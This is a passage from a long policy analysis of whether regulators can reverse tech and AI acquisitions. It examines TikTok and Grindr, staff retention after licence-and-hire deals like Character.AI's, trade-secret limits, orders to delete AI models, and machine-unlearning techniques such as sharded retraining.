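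How independent the joint venture becomes depends largely on terms that the companies have not published. If it received one copy of ByteDance's code and now develops it alone, its dependence on ByteDance will shrink as its engineers replace the old code. If it relies on ByteDance for improvements, it will remain dependent for as long as the product exists. The two companies are also tied financially. Before the deal closed, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance could still receive about half of the American business's profits through licence fees and its remaining shares.

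American officials worried that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched, so they needed control over the copy of the algorithm that served Americans. They never tried to remove the algorithm from ByteDance. The ease of copying a model was therefore an advantage, whereas it was an obstacle in the Manus case because Beijing reportedly wanted Meta to keep nothing.

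It also made the result easier to check, at least in principle, because inspectors know which copy of TikTok to examine and which servers it runs on. At Meta, they would have to prove that no copy existed anywhere. But the Justice Department told a federal court in 2024 that TikTok's source code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. The code also changes constantly, and reading it does not reveal everything the trained weights will do.

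The joint venture was still in place when Chambers published its analysis in the second half of 2026, with American investors holding a majority and ByteDance under 20%. The analysis contrasts China's demand for a return to the earlier state with the American willingness to reorganise a business as it stands, and describes the Chinese approach as far harder to carry out. Returning TikTok to its earlier state was hardly an option, because it would have meant reviving an independent Musical.ly, an app that had not existed since 2018.

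### Grindr: data the owner had already seen

Selling a company does not undo the access its former owner already had to its data. The Chinese games company Kunlun bought about 60% of Grindr, an American dating app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, in 2016 and the rest in 2018, without submitting either purchase to CFIUS. In 2019 Reuters reported that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, including private messages and HIV status. Reuters found no evidence of misuse, but CFIUS still pressed Kunlun to sell. In 2020 a group of investors called San Vicente bought Grindr for about $608 million, which gave Kunlun a large profit. The sale cut off further access but left it unclear whether anyone in Beijing had kept a copy of the data. A copied record of someone's HIV status can still be used against them decades later, whereas copied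 AI methods matter less each year as newer ones replace them.

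## Can the staff and their know-how be sent back?

Although a court can order a platform to hand over shares, files and contracts, it cannot make an engineer work for a particular employer. American judges have long refused to force people to work under employment contracts, partly because the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude and partly because judges have no good way to supervise reluctant work. A 1992 British law also bars such orders. In the EU, employment contracts pass automatically to the new owner when a business changes hands, but the Court of Justice held in Katsikas (1992) that an employee may refuse to work for the new owner. Competition authorities also lack the leverage that Beijing had over Manus's founders.

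However, courts can sometimes forbid people to do certain work. In 1852 an English judge would not make the opera singer Johanna Wagner perform at the London theatre that had hired her, but he forbade her to sing at a rival theatre. Modern court orders are also indirect.

### Staff terms in divestiture orders

Most staff terms bind the seller and leave employees free to choose whether to move. The US Justice Department uses similar wording from case to case. Its 2020 judgment on the merger of phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint required them to sell Sprint's prepaid business to Dish, a satellite television company. They had to tell Dish who worked in that business, let it interview them and not interfere with its job offers. For anyone who accepted, they had to waive non-compete agreements and "vest all unvested pension and other equity rights".

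The last of these terms would matter a lot in an AI case, because platforms pay AI researchers partly in shares that the researchers receive only if they stay until a set date. An engineer with $3 million in such shares would normally lose them by leaving, but a term like this would let the engineer keep them when joining the buyer. The buyer would still have to offer competitive pay from then on.

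Many orders also stop the seller from hiring people back for a year or two, usually with an exception for anyone the buyer dismisses. Some require the seller to pay key employees a bonus for staying with the business until the sale or for moving to the buyer.

Another approach is to give the buyer access to staff who stay with the seller. In drug cases, the FTC often requires the seller's experts to teach the buyer how to make the product. Microsoft's loan of former Inflection engineers served a similar purpose, although the companies had agreed on it themselves. Teaching works better for a settled process, such as running a data pipeline, than for research judgement, such as knowing which experiments are worth the computing time. Experts who work for a competitor also have little reason to teach well.

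As with the Saltzer physicians, none of these terms guarantees that anyone will move.

### How long acquired teams stay together

The best evidence on how quickly acquired teams disperse comes from *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) by J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. Kim used US Census Bureau records on about 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. The study compares 230,000 employees of those start-ups with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired directly in the year of the acquisition, matching the two groups on earnings, age and gender.

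In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. In *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, Somers reports 33% and 12% from an earlier version of the study. The gap narrowed later, which suggests that people who dislike the new employer tend to find out quickly. Higher earners were more likely to leave.

The 34% understates the loss in one respect, because Kim left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for at least two quarters. With them included, about 40% of the non-founding staff had left. The records don't show whether people resigned or lost their jobs, but Kim found no major difference between the two groups in how often leavers became unemployed, which is some evidence against mass dismissals.

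Kim attributes much of the difference to choice, since most employees of a start-up have no say in who buys it. Acquired workers were roughly 50% more likely to leave if their start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, which Kim measured by how often each firm's former employees had moved to young companies. In a licence-and-hire deal, each person accepts an individual offer, so departures may be closer to the ordinary rate. But AI researchers now get more outside offers than most of Kim's workers did. Kim's figures are therefore at best a rough guide to AI deals.

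These figures still give an idea of how many staff would remain at the platform if an order came two years after an acquisition. Of 50 employees, about 30 would remain after one year. If another 15% of those left in the second year, a little above the rate for ordinary new hires, about 25 would remain. A developer may depend on five particular people. If each independently had an even chance of still being there, the chance that all five remained would be about 3%.

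Colleagues often stay or leave together. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, found a smaller turnover gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders had stayed, the employees had worked together for longer, or the buyer had kept the start-up structurally separate. *Acqui-hires*, a study of start-ups bought for their people, found that buyers tended to keep a team together if its know-how was disruptive and disperse it otherwise. A platform may therefore have its own reasons to keep a valuable AI team together, which would also make the team easier to separate.

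A restored developer can also recruit people who have left the platform, and may find them easier to persuade than those still earning large salaries there. Some will have started their own companies. Kim (2020) finds in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* that being acquired substantially increases the rate at which employees do so. Those companies may restore some of the lost competition without any order, but they don't help the original developer.

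### What is left to return to

Engineers willing to go back would also need a functioning employer. In August 2024, *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* (Goldman, 2024) described hiring a start-up's founders and some of its staff as the new blueprint for large technology companies. By then, three prominent AI developers had already been through such a deal, and Windsurf followed a year later.

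| Company | Deal | What the remaining company did next |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Turned to business customers; said in November 2024 that it would stop competing to build the most advanced models |
| Adept, a maker of AI agents | Amazon, June 2024 | Kept its agent software but gave up raising money for its own large models |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Ran its chatbot app for two years, then filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |
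| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | Agreed within days to be bought by Cognition, which cut 30 jobs and offered the other 200 or so employees money to leave |

Inflection and Adept both survived as companies but stopped training leading models. Losing staff may not have been the reason. Adept said its original plan would have required it to devote much of its attention to fundraising, and the cost of training was rising for everyone. Some developers may have accepted these deals because they already expected to fall behind. But once the research team had left, returning to that work would have required hiring a new team as well as raising the money.

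Windsurf was rescued fastest. Its product and customers were valuable enough for Cognition to agree to buy it over a weekend, so a maker of software tools may survive the loss of its leaders better than a maker of models. The remaining staff still faced uncertainty, and any engineers who left Google for Windsurf today would be joining Cognition.

Character.AI has the best-documented history. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left for Google as part of the $2.7 billion deal. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that days later the new interim chief executive, previously the company's top lawyer, faced questions from about 100 employees about the company's future. The company later stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general models that products run on, and adapted open-weight models, which anyone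 can download.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Families had sued over the suicides of teenagers who used the chatbots, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several of those cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Kentucky also sued the company and both founders (Commonwealth of Kentucky, *Complaint*).

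The cost of running the service probably contributed more to Character.AI's bankruptcy than the lawsuits or the loss of staff. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, but its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

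The founders' departure may still have made it harder for the company to recover. Investors had put in $150 million in 2023, when two well-known researchers led it, and Koebler notes that the large AI companies survive similar losses by raising more money or using advertising revenue. The declaration also said that many employees had quit because they doubted the company's future. Those doubts could have come from the founders' exit, the losses, the lawsuits or all three, so nobody can say whether the company would have survived if Google had never made its offer.

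In its last months, Character.AI went through something close to a second licence-and-hire deal, this time with Disney. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left to become Disney's chief technology officer in September 2026. Disney then agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence and some other assets. *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬* (杨, 2026) reports from court filings that Disney also agreed to hire more than 60 of about 86 employees. Their pay would total about $180 million over three years, plus $30 million in retention bonuses, partly due one and two years after the deal closes.

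The rest went to auction on 1 December. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the Character.AI team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that there were 21 million user accounts. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

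Disney's planned pay and bonuses come to about $210 million, roughly four times what the two buyers offered for everything else. The comparison is imperfect because salaries pay for future work and the company was selling under pressure. Even so, it suggests that a regulator who recovered only the files and the brand would recover the smaller part of what a buyer wants. Disney's offer averages about $1 million per person a year, so at that rate a restored developer would need $50 million a year to rehire a team of 50, before paying for any computing.

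If a court ordered Google today to reverse its 2024 deal, the order would come about 28 months after the founders left. Google could give up its licence, and the court could lift any restrictions on the founders. But the app is about to change owners, and most of the remaining staff are due to join Disney. The founders would have to start again, which would be easier with a new company.

### Restricting know-how without moving people

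If staff will not go back, a court may still be able to limit how they use what they know. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It can cover a recipe for mixing training data or a list of failed experiments, but not an engineer's general skill.

Waymo's case against Uber is the best-known example from the technology industry. Anthony Levandowski was an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber agreed to buy that August. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. In May, federal judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from any work on lidar, the laser sensors at the centre of the dispute.

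The judge did not require Uber to dismiss Levandowski or close its self-driving project. He considered some of Waymo's claimed secrets to be general engineering approaches. Uber dismissed Levandowski soon afterwards for not cooperating with its investigation. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its vehicles.

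In an AI case where someone had taken files, a similar order could keep an engineer off a particular model while inspectors looked for copied code or data. But Waymo had a record of downloads, and a person who remembers which training methods failed leaves no such record. After a licence-and-hire deal there may be no wrongdoing, because the licence allows the platform to use the information. Even if a regulator cancelled the licence, the developer would have to identify each secret and show that the platform was using it.

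Some American courts go further and accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a former employer block or delay a new job if the employee could hardly do it without drawing on trade secrets. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting a similar job at Quaker for about five months. The manager knew PepsiCo's plans for sports drinks, and Quaker made Gatorade, a competitor. A similar delay might be useful in AI, where plans and methods go out of date quickly, but it would not bring the employee back.

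California, where many AI companies are based, rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. State law voids most non-compete agreements, and in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002) a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would impose a non-compete that the employee had never accepted. A federal trade-secret law passed in 2016 does not let a judge stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions the judge places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not "merely on the information the person knows".

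California still protects trade secrets, and the Waymo case took place there. Its ban on non-compete agreements also has an exception that lets people who sell their own business agree not to compete with the buyer. A founder who sold a company outright could be bound by such a promise, and an order to undo the sale would need to cancel that promise. In a licence-and-hire deal, the founders may have sold no shares. If so, the exception probably doesn't apply and they are already free to leave.

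### Workers' freedom and the regulator's aim

Some staff terms help both the employees and the regulator. Lifting a non-compete or paying out unvested shares gives engineers more choice and the restored developer a better chance of recruiting them. A ban on rehiring protects the developer for its first year or two, but an engineer who moves and then regrets it cannot go back to what may be the best-paying employer in the field. The usual exception for people the buyer dismisses does not help someone who wants to resign.

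Restricting how the platform uses the engineers' know-how does more harm. If a regulator barred 40 engineers from working on language models for a year, the platform would lose some of its advantage, but the engineers' skills would also go out of date and the public would lose a year of their work. That might be justified if the engineers had stolen something, but in most of these deals they have only accepted a better job offer.

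Employees can also lose when a platform absorbs their company. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, presents a mathematical model in which a company buys its main rival for workers with a rare skill in order to close it down, and can then pay those workers less. If that happens in AI, restoring an independent developer would help even the engineers who stay at the platform, because having another possible employer would strengthen their bargaining position. The model doesn't measure how often this happens, and the large pay packages at AI companies suggest that competition for their best researchers remains strong.

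Break-ups can also hurt workers. In *Rethinking Breakups*, Hafiz found that the break-up of the Bell telephone system in the 1980s badly weakened its main union. The share of telecommunications workers who belonged to a union fell from 56% before the break-up to 24% by 2001. Few AI researchers belong to unions, so that harm matters less here, but Hafiz also lists layoffs and lost benefits. A small developer that has just left a platform could easily run short of money, lay off staff and cut benefits.

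Employees who have a choice may not choose the independent developer. Сизов (2026) reports in *Disney хоче найняти більшість працівників збанкрутілого стартапу Character.AI* that, according to a court filing, the "vast majority" of Character.AI staff who received offers from Disney accepted them. Their employer was failing, so staying was an unusually poor alternative. A developer newly separated from a platform would also have uncertain prospects, and it would have to recruit people who already had secure, well-paid jobs.

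## Can a regulator order a model deleted?

Unlike an engineer's memory, a model is a file that its owner can destroy. Authorities in the United States and South Korea have issued deletion orders, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requiring companies to destroy models built from data they had no right to use. The known orders covered models built for narrow tasks, such as recognising faces or predicting failed payments. No court or regulator appears to have ordered the destruction of a large general-purpose model, or to have used a deletion order to undo a merger.

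### The FTC's orders

The FTC issues deletion orders as part of its consumer-protection work, which is separate from its work on mergers. The first well-known order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used an app to collect data about Facebook users. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to destroy that data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from it. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest the case.

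The next order affected a company that was still selling its technology. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and had combined users' photos with public datasets to train face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, introduced the term "affected work product" for any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information collected from Ever's users. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted by the World Privacy Forum. He said the agency had previously let companies keep such technology.

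In 2022 the FTC applied the same term to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had collected data from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. The companies also paid $1.5 million. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not accused them of training any model on the data. The companies may therefore have had no model to delete.

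The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which Rite Aid agreed to in December 2023, went further than the earlier orders. Rite Aid had to find every outside company that had received the shoppers' images or any model derived from them, tell it to delete what it had received and demand written confirmation. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

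Smaller businesses owned by large platforms have faced similar terms. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from customer videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

The FTC (2025) voted 5–0 to approve an order against the location-data company Gravy Analytics. The FTC's proposed *Decision and Order* allowed the company to keep its models if it obtained proof of consumers' consent within 90 days or made the data and models impossible to link to individuals. It also required the company to tell recent customers that the FTC required deletion of the data they had received.

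| Company and year | What it had to destroy besides the original data | Deadline for models | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Algorithms and other work originating in the app's data | 10 days | Sworn statement and a list of recipients |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models developed with users' biometric data; face measurements made without consent | 90 days | Sworn statement, then a compliance report after a year |
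| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models developed with children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Models and data derived from shoppers' images | 45 days | Sworn statement; request for confirmation from recipients |
| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Models and data developed with location records collected without consent | 90 days | Sworn statement |

The other companies in the table settled, so no court has had to decide whether the FTC could impose such a deletion on a company that fought it.

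The FTC has since shown less interest in the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement terms the FTC listed don't require anyone to delete anything. Clarifai, which the agency did not accuse of wrongdoing, still certified in April that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai didn't say how many models there were or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed copies or derived models survive elsewhere.

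Government policy has moved in the same direction. In its 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency has already set aside one order, against the AI writing service Rytr, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### How far "in whole or in part" reaches

The phrase sets no minimum amount of unlawful data. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it to mean that a company must delete an entire model even if it obtained most of the training data legally. On a literal reading, one unlawful photo among a million would be enough to require deletion, although the FTC has never tried to enforce the phrase that strictly in court.

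Derived models are harder to classify. Suppose Everalbum had adjusted an affected face-recognition model to work on security cameras, using only new, lawful images. The adjusted model would contain the old weights in altered form, so it would almost certainly count as developed partly with Ever users' data. Now suppose the company had used the affected model to label lawful images and trained a new model on those labels. That model would have learned from the unlawful photos only indirectly. The FTC could argue that the company had still used those photos to develop the new model, and the company could argue that it had not trained the model on any of them.

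"Originated" in the Cambridge Analytica order and "derived" in the Rite Aid order suggest that there can be several steps between the data and the model, so both orders probably cover the freshly trained model. The Gravy Analytics order covers "derived data" as well as models, but only if the company still has custody or control of them. None of the orders mentions training on another model's outputs, so a regulator that wanted to cover distillation would be wise to name it.

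### Europe and South Korea

European data-protection authorities can order a company to erase personal data or stop using it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings those authorities together, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that this power can extend to AI models, but described deleting the model as a late step. An authority might first impose a fine, temporarily restrict the model's use or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of data, the cost and feasibility of the measure, and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

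The opinion is relevant to mergers because it discusses companies that acquire a model someone else trained unlawfully. The new owner must be able to show that its own use is lawful, which includes checking where the data came from and whether a court or authority has already found a violation. A platform that bought an AI developer could therefore face an erasure order over something the developer did before the sale.

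However, the GDPR does not apply to a model's operation if the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data from it is insignificant. The EDPB warns that a company's assertion is not enough to establish this. If the company can prove it, the unlawful training does not affect later use of the model, although the authority can still act over the training itself. The FTC's wording, by contrast, applies whether or not anyone could recover the data from the model.

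European authorities have rarely used these powers against large models. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over ChatGPT, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe and none that has survived.

South Korea went further in January 2025, when its privacy regulator, the PIPC, ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model. Alipay had built the model for Apple to estimate how likely each customer's payment was to fail, using data on about 40 million users that it got from the payment company Kakao Pay. According to the PIPC, Alipay received the data daily and kept updating the model with it. The PIPC fined Kakao Pay and Apple but not Alipay, which it only ordered to destroy the model, the privacy association IAPP reports. In June 2026 a Seoul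 court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its own penalties (Edaily). That ruling supports the finding that Kakao Pay shared the data unlawfully, but the case did not test the order against Alipay.

### Copyright law

Under an older power in American copyright law, a judge who finds infringement may order the destruction or "other reasonable disposition" of the infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, such as printing plates and master tapes. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work.

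To grant such a request, a court would have to find that a model resembles a copy or a printing plate. That argument is strongest if ordinary prompts produce long passages of a protected work, and weakest if the training affected only the model's general skill with language. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, since simple prompts reproduced them almost word for word. The same month, a London judge ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the pictures used in training. The cases involved different laws and models, so both rulings could be right.

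The best-known American settlement so far treated datasets and models separately. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, which requires no permission. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated books. In September Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, but it did not have to destroy any model.

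That outcome follows from the ruling. If the training was lawful, the unlawful copies were the files, and destroying them dealt with the infringement and left the models unchanged. A court that found the training unlawful would have more reason to consider destroying the model. It could still choose a payment or licence instead, because under the statute courts "may" order destruction but don't have to.

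A company can also agree to replace a model as part of a settlement. When the music generator Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025, it agreed to retire its existing models after launching licensed ones in 2026. Retiring a model only ends its public use, so the company can keep the file unless the agreement forbids it.

### What an order would have to cover after a merger

Consider Alder, the imaginary developer whose model reads contracts for law firms. Twelve months after buying it, the platform had trained its assistant's main model partly on two million answers from Alder's model. An order meant to remove what the platform gained could contain these terms:

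1. "Alder's material" means the weights, code, training data and customer documents that the platform obtained from Alder, along with any answers from Alder's models.
2. An "affected model" is any model that the platform developed, in whole or in part, using Alder's material or the weights or answers of another affected model.
3. Within 14 days, the platform must stop training on Alder's material. It must also list all affected models, the location of every copy and any outside company that has one.
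4. Before destroying anything, the platform must give Alder's new owner a working copy of Alder's code, data and models.
5. Within 90 days, the platform must destroy its own copies of Alder's material and all affected models, including backups and versions saved during training. It must tell outside recipients to do the same.
6. A senior officer must confirm the destruction under oath, and an inspector chosen by the regulator may examine storage and training records.
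7. If another law requires the platform to keep a copy, an independent custodian must hold it, and the platform may not run it.

The fourth term is there because deletion alone does not restore the developer. If the platform had the only complete copy of Alder's model, destroying it would leave customers with one fewer product. The seventh term addresses a gap in the FTC's orders, which generally let the company itself keep material it needs for a lawsuit or another legal duty. A large platform is often involved in several lawsuits, so a copy could remain on its servers for years.

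Three months after closing, the platform would have had little difficulty meeting these terms. It had copied Alder's weights and trained one derived model from them, and it could delete both without affecting its main assistant.

At twelve months, the words "in whole or in part" would make a large difference. If the two million answers averaged 500 tokens each, the platform used about one billion tokens of Alder's material. If it trained the main model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, Alder's material made up about one part in 15,000 of the training data. The main model would still be an affected model. So would a smaller version for phones distilled from it, and next year's model if engineers had trained it on the current model's answers.

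If the second term left out the chain, the platform could easily get around it by training a new model on the main model's answers and then deleting the main model on time. The platform would keep much of the main model's ability.

A regulator would also need a legal basis to order all this. The FTC's past deletion orders punished companies for obtaining or using people's data unlawfully, whereas the platform bought Alder and its material openly. A competition authority would first have to show that the merger was illegal, and then that deletion was necessary to restore competition. The Bazaarvoice judgment suggests American officials may prefer to strengthen the new competitor and let the acquirer keep what it learned.

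A privacy case might be simpler if Alder had promised customers not to train on their contracts and the platform trained on them anyway. In 2014 FTC staff warned Facebook that it would have to honour WhatsApp's privacy promises after buying the company. But the case would cover only the data that Alder had made promises about, and the platform would keep Alder's code and methods.

### Is deletion worth the cost?

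Destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to justify when only one part in 15,000 of its training data is at issue. Defenders of deletion can answer that a rule with no minimum share encourages companies to keep doubtful data out of their main models, so that they lose only a side project if a regulator objects. The share of data is also a poor guide to its importance. If the platform used Alder's answers late in training to teach the assistant to read contracts, those answers may account for most of its skill at that task and almost none of its other abilities.

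For a merger, a better test would be how much the material improved the model. Engineers can estimate this by training two small models, one with the material and one without, and comparing them on the tasks that matter to competition. If there is little difference, a regulator could follow the EDPB's approach and order the platform to remove the material from future training. A large difference would strengthen the case for retraining or deletion. The platform's engineers would probably have to run the test, so an inspector would need to check their choices.

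Deletion could also hurt people who had no part in the deal. The FTC's orders mostly avoided this problem because few consumers relied on Cambridge Analytica's algorithms or Rite Aid's face recognition. But millions of people may rely on a platform's assistant at work. A court could let the platform keep running the model while it trains a replacement without Alder's material. That would protect users, but it would also let the platform benefit from the merger for several more months. Even with that delay, courts may be reluctant to order deletion. In the Evanston hospital case, the FTC's commissioners found the merger illegal but left it in place, partly to protect patients.

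Deletion may also hurt rich companies least. A small developer may not survive the loss of its only model, while a platform can pay for another training run and still has the engineers who know what worked. Everalbum was small, but it said that by the time of its settlement it had already released a face-recognition model trained without Ever users' data. Clarifai's deletion came twelve years after it received the photos, long after newer techniques had replaced those used in 2014.

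A fine might deter a platform even less, and the FTC often cannot impose one for a first violation. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also took away an important way for the agency to recover money for consumers. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel argue that this makes model destruction especially powerful for the FTC. A platform that has to retrain a model loses months to its competitors, which it cannot recover the way it can recover the money. Early orders would therefore deter platforms more than late ones. A ban like Rite Aid's would also hurt a rich company more than deletion alone, because the company could not simply train a replacement and use it.

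The hardest objection to answer is that a regulator may never know whether the company obeyed. In all five orders in the table, the main proof that the models are gone is the company's own sworn statement. The FTC can demand records and interview employees who agree to talk, and it promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. But none of the deletion clauses has an outside expert search for remaining copies. Foreign companies may not even send a statement. In 2022, France's data-protection authority ordered the American face-recognition company Clearview AI to delete data about people in France. The next year, it fined Clearview another €5.2 million because the company had sent no proof of compliance.

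Sworn statements still give a regulator some protection against a platform that secretly keeps using a whole model. An officer who lies in one risks prosecution, and training a large model involves many engineers and leaves extensive records, so any of those engineers could expose the lie. Sworn statements give much less protection against a forgotten backup, or a derived model whose origins nobody recorded, because the officer could swear in good faith that everything was gone. Whether tests on the models could reveal what remains is a technical question.

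## Can a model be made to lose what it has absorbed?

A platform ordered to give up what it took from a developer would usually rather repair its main model than destroy it. It could try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. Much of the research on unlearning began with privacy law, which lets a person ask a company to erase a few records. A merger poses the same problem on a much larger scale, because the platform may have absorbed a whole company's work in several forms.

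### How a developer's technology enters the platform's models

The most direct path is to reuse the developer's weights, either unchanged or after further training. Weight files are large, so copying them usually leaves traces in storage and access logs, and a training run's settings normally include the name of the model it started from.

The platform can also keep its own model and train it on the developer's data. Training software works from a list of datasets, so the record of what the model was trained on is good as long as the developer's files stay separate. The record gets worse once engineers clean the files and mix them into a larger collection, unless they label each document with its source.

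Merging combines the weights of two models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in the other, it becomes 0.40 in the merged model. The two models need the same structure, and merging usually works well only if both were derived from the same original model. Merging requires no training run, so the only record of it may be a short script.

Distillation leaves a log of the prompts sent to the developer's model and a file of its outputs, and the platform holds both after an acquisition.

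Finally, the platform's engineers can copy the developer's methods. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, had found that its model learned better when it was trained on short contracts before long ones. An engineer who hears this in a meeting can apply it to the platform's own documents without using any of Alder's files.

| Path | Record it usually leaves | What complete removal requires |
|---|---|---|
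| Reused weights | File copies, access logs, training settings | Deleting every copy and every model built from one |
| Further training on the developer's data | Dataset lists, training logs | Retraining without the data |
| Merging | A script or settings file naming both models | Rebuilding from the platform's own model |
| Distillation | Questions, stored answers, training logs | Retraining without the answers |
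| Copied methods | Sometimes code or design notes, often nothing | No known procedure |

### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove the influence of data is to train the model again without it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use retraining as the standard for a strict definition, which researchers call exact unlearning. Let D be the data the platform may keep, A the data it must remove, T its training procedure and U its unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

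U(T(D + A), A) has the same probability distribution as T(D).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. After exact unlearning, each possible model is as likely to result as it would have been if the platform had never used A.

Retraining meets this definition but is expensive, so Bourtoule and colleagues designed a system that needs only partial retraining. They divide the training data into separate shards, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions, for example by a vote. Each document affects only one model, so with 20 equal shards, deleting a document means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

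The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. A randomly placed document has a 95% chance of being outside any given one of the 20 shards, so deleting K such documents affects 20 × (1 − 0.95^K) shards on average.

| Scattered deletions | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

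Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards. A developer's data could run to millions of documents, and if the platform had spread them randomly across the shards, removing them would mean retraining every shard.

The platform could avoid this by putting all the developer's data in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest something similar for data that users are especially likely to want deleted. But the platform would have to plan for a separation before training, and sharding can make the system less accurate. In the researchers' tests, using 20 shards reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, such as recognising house numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it lowered the rate at which the system's five best guesses included the correct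 label by 19 percentage points. Developers normally train a single large language model on all the data, partly because models trained on separate shards would each have too little to learn from.

Another part of the same proposal fits current practice better. The engineers add each shard's data in slices and save the model before each one. To remove a document, they go back to the last version saved before its slice and resume training without the document. Developers of large models also save versions during training. If Alder's two million answers went in near the end, and the platform kept a version from just before, it could remove their influence exactly with a small fraction of the computation a full run takes. A saved version would not help if the answers were mixed in from the start.

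### Does approximate unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the existing weights. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes one such method, states the goal as

P(y | x) for the unlearned model ≈ P(y | x) for the retrained model,

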